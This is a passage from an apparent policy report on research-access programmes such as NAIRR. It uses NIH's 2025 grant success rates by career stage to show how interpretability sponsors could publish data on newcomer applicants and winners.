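No interpretability access programme appears to publish what share of its participants are newcomers or how many of those newcomers stay in the field. In June 2026, NSF's *Evaluation and Assessment* page listed no evaluation of NAIRR among its recent reports. Antypas had said in 2025 that a full NAIRR would need both short-term and long-term assessments. NSF's evaluation plan for the following year proposed a possible survey of declined applicants, but for its undergraduate research programme rather than for NAIRR.

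NIH shows what sponsors could publish. NIH (2026) gives the number of applicants and winners for its main type of research grant at each career stage:

| Applicants in 2025 | Applied | Won | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-career, with no earlier large NIH grant | 6,065 | 1,144 | 18.9% |
| Later-career, with no earlier large NIH grant | 7,639 | 761 | 10.0% |
| Earlier grant, but about to run out of NIH funding | 8,740 | 1,475 | 16.9% |
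| Earlier grant, with NIH funding continuing | 12,770 | 2,505 | 19.6% |

At NIH, people without an earlier large grant made up 39% of applicants but 32% of winners. Nearly all of the gap came from those later in their careers, since early-career researchers, whom NIH deliberately favours, did almost as well as established ones. These figures can't show whether reviewers were unfair or how many winners would have succeeded without the money. NIH also counts anyone who hasn't held one of its large grants as new, even someone who has studied the same subject for twenty years.

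An interpretability sponsor could publish a similar table after its first round, counting researchers as newcomers if they had no earlier work on model internals. Outsiders could already build part of such a table for NAIRR from the NAIRR Pilot's public list of projects, but they would need NSF's help to find out who had applied and been refused.
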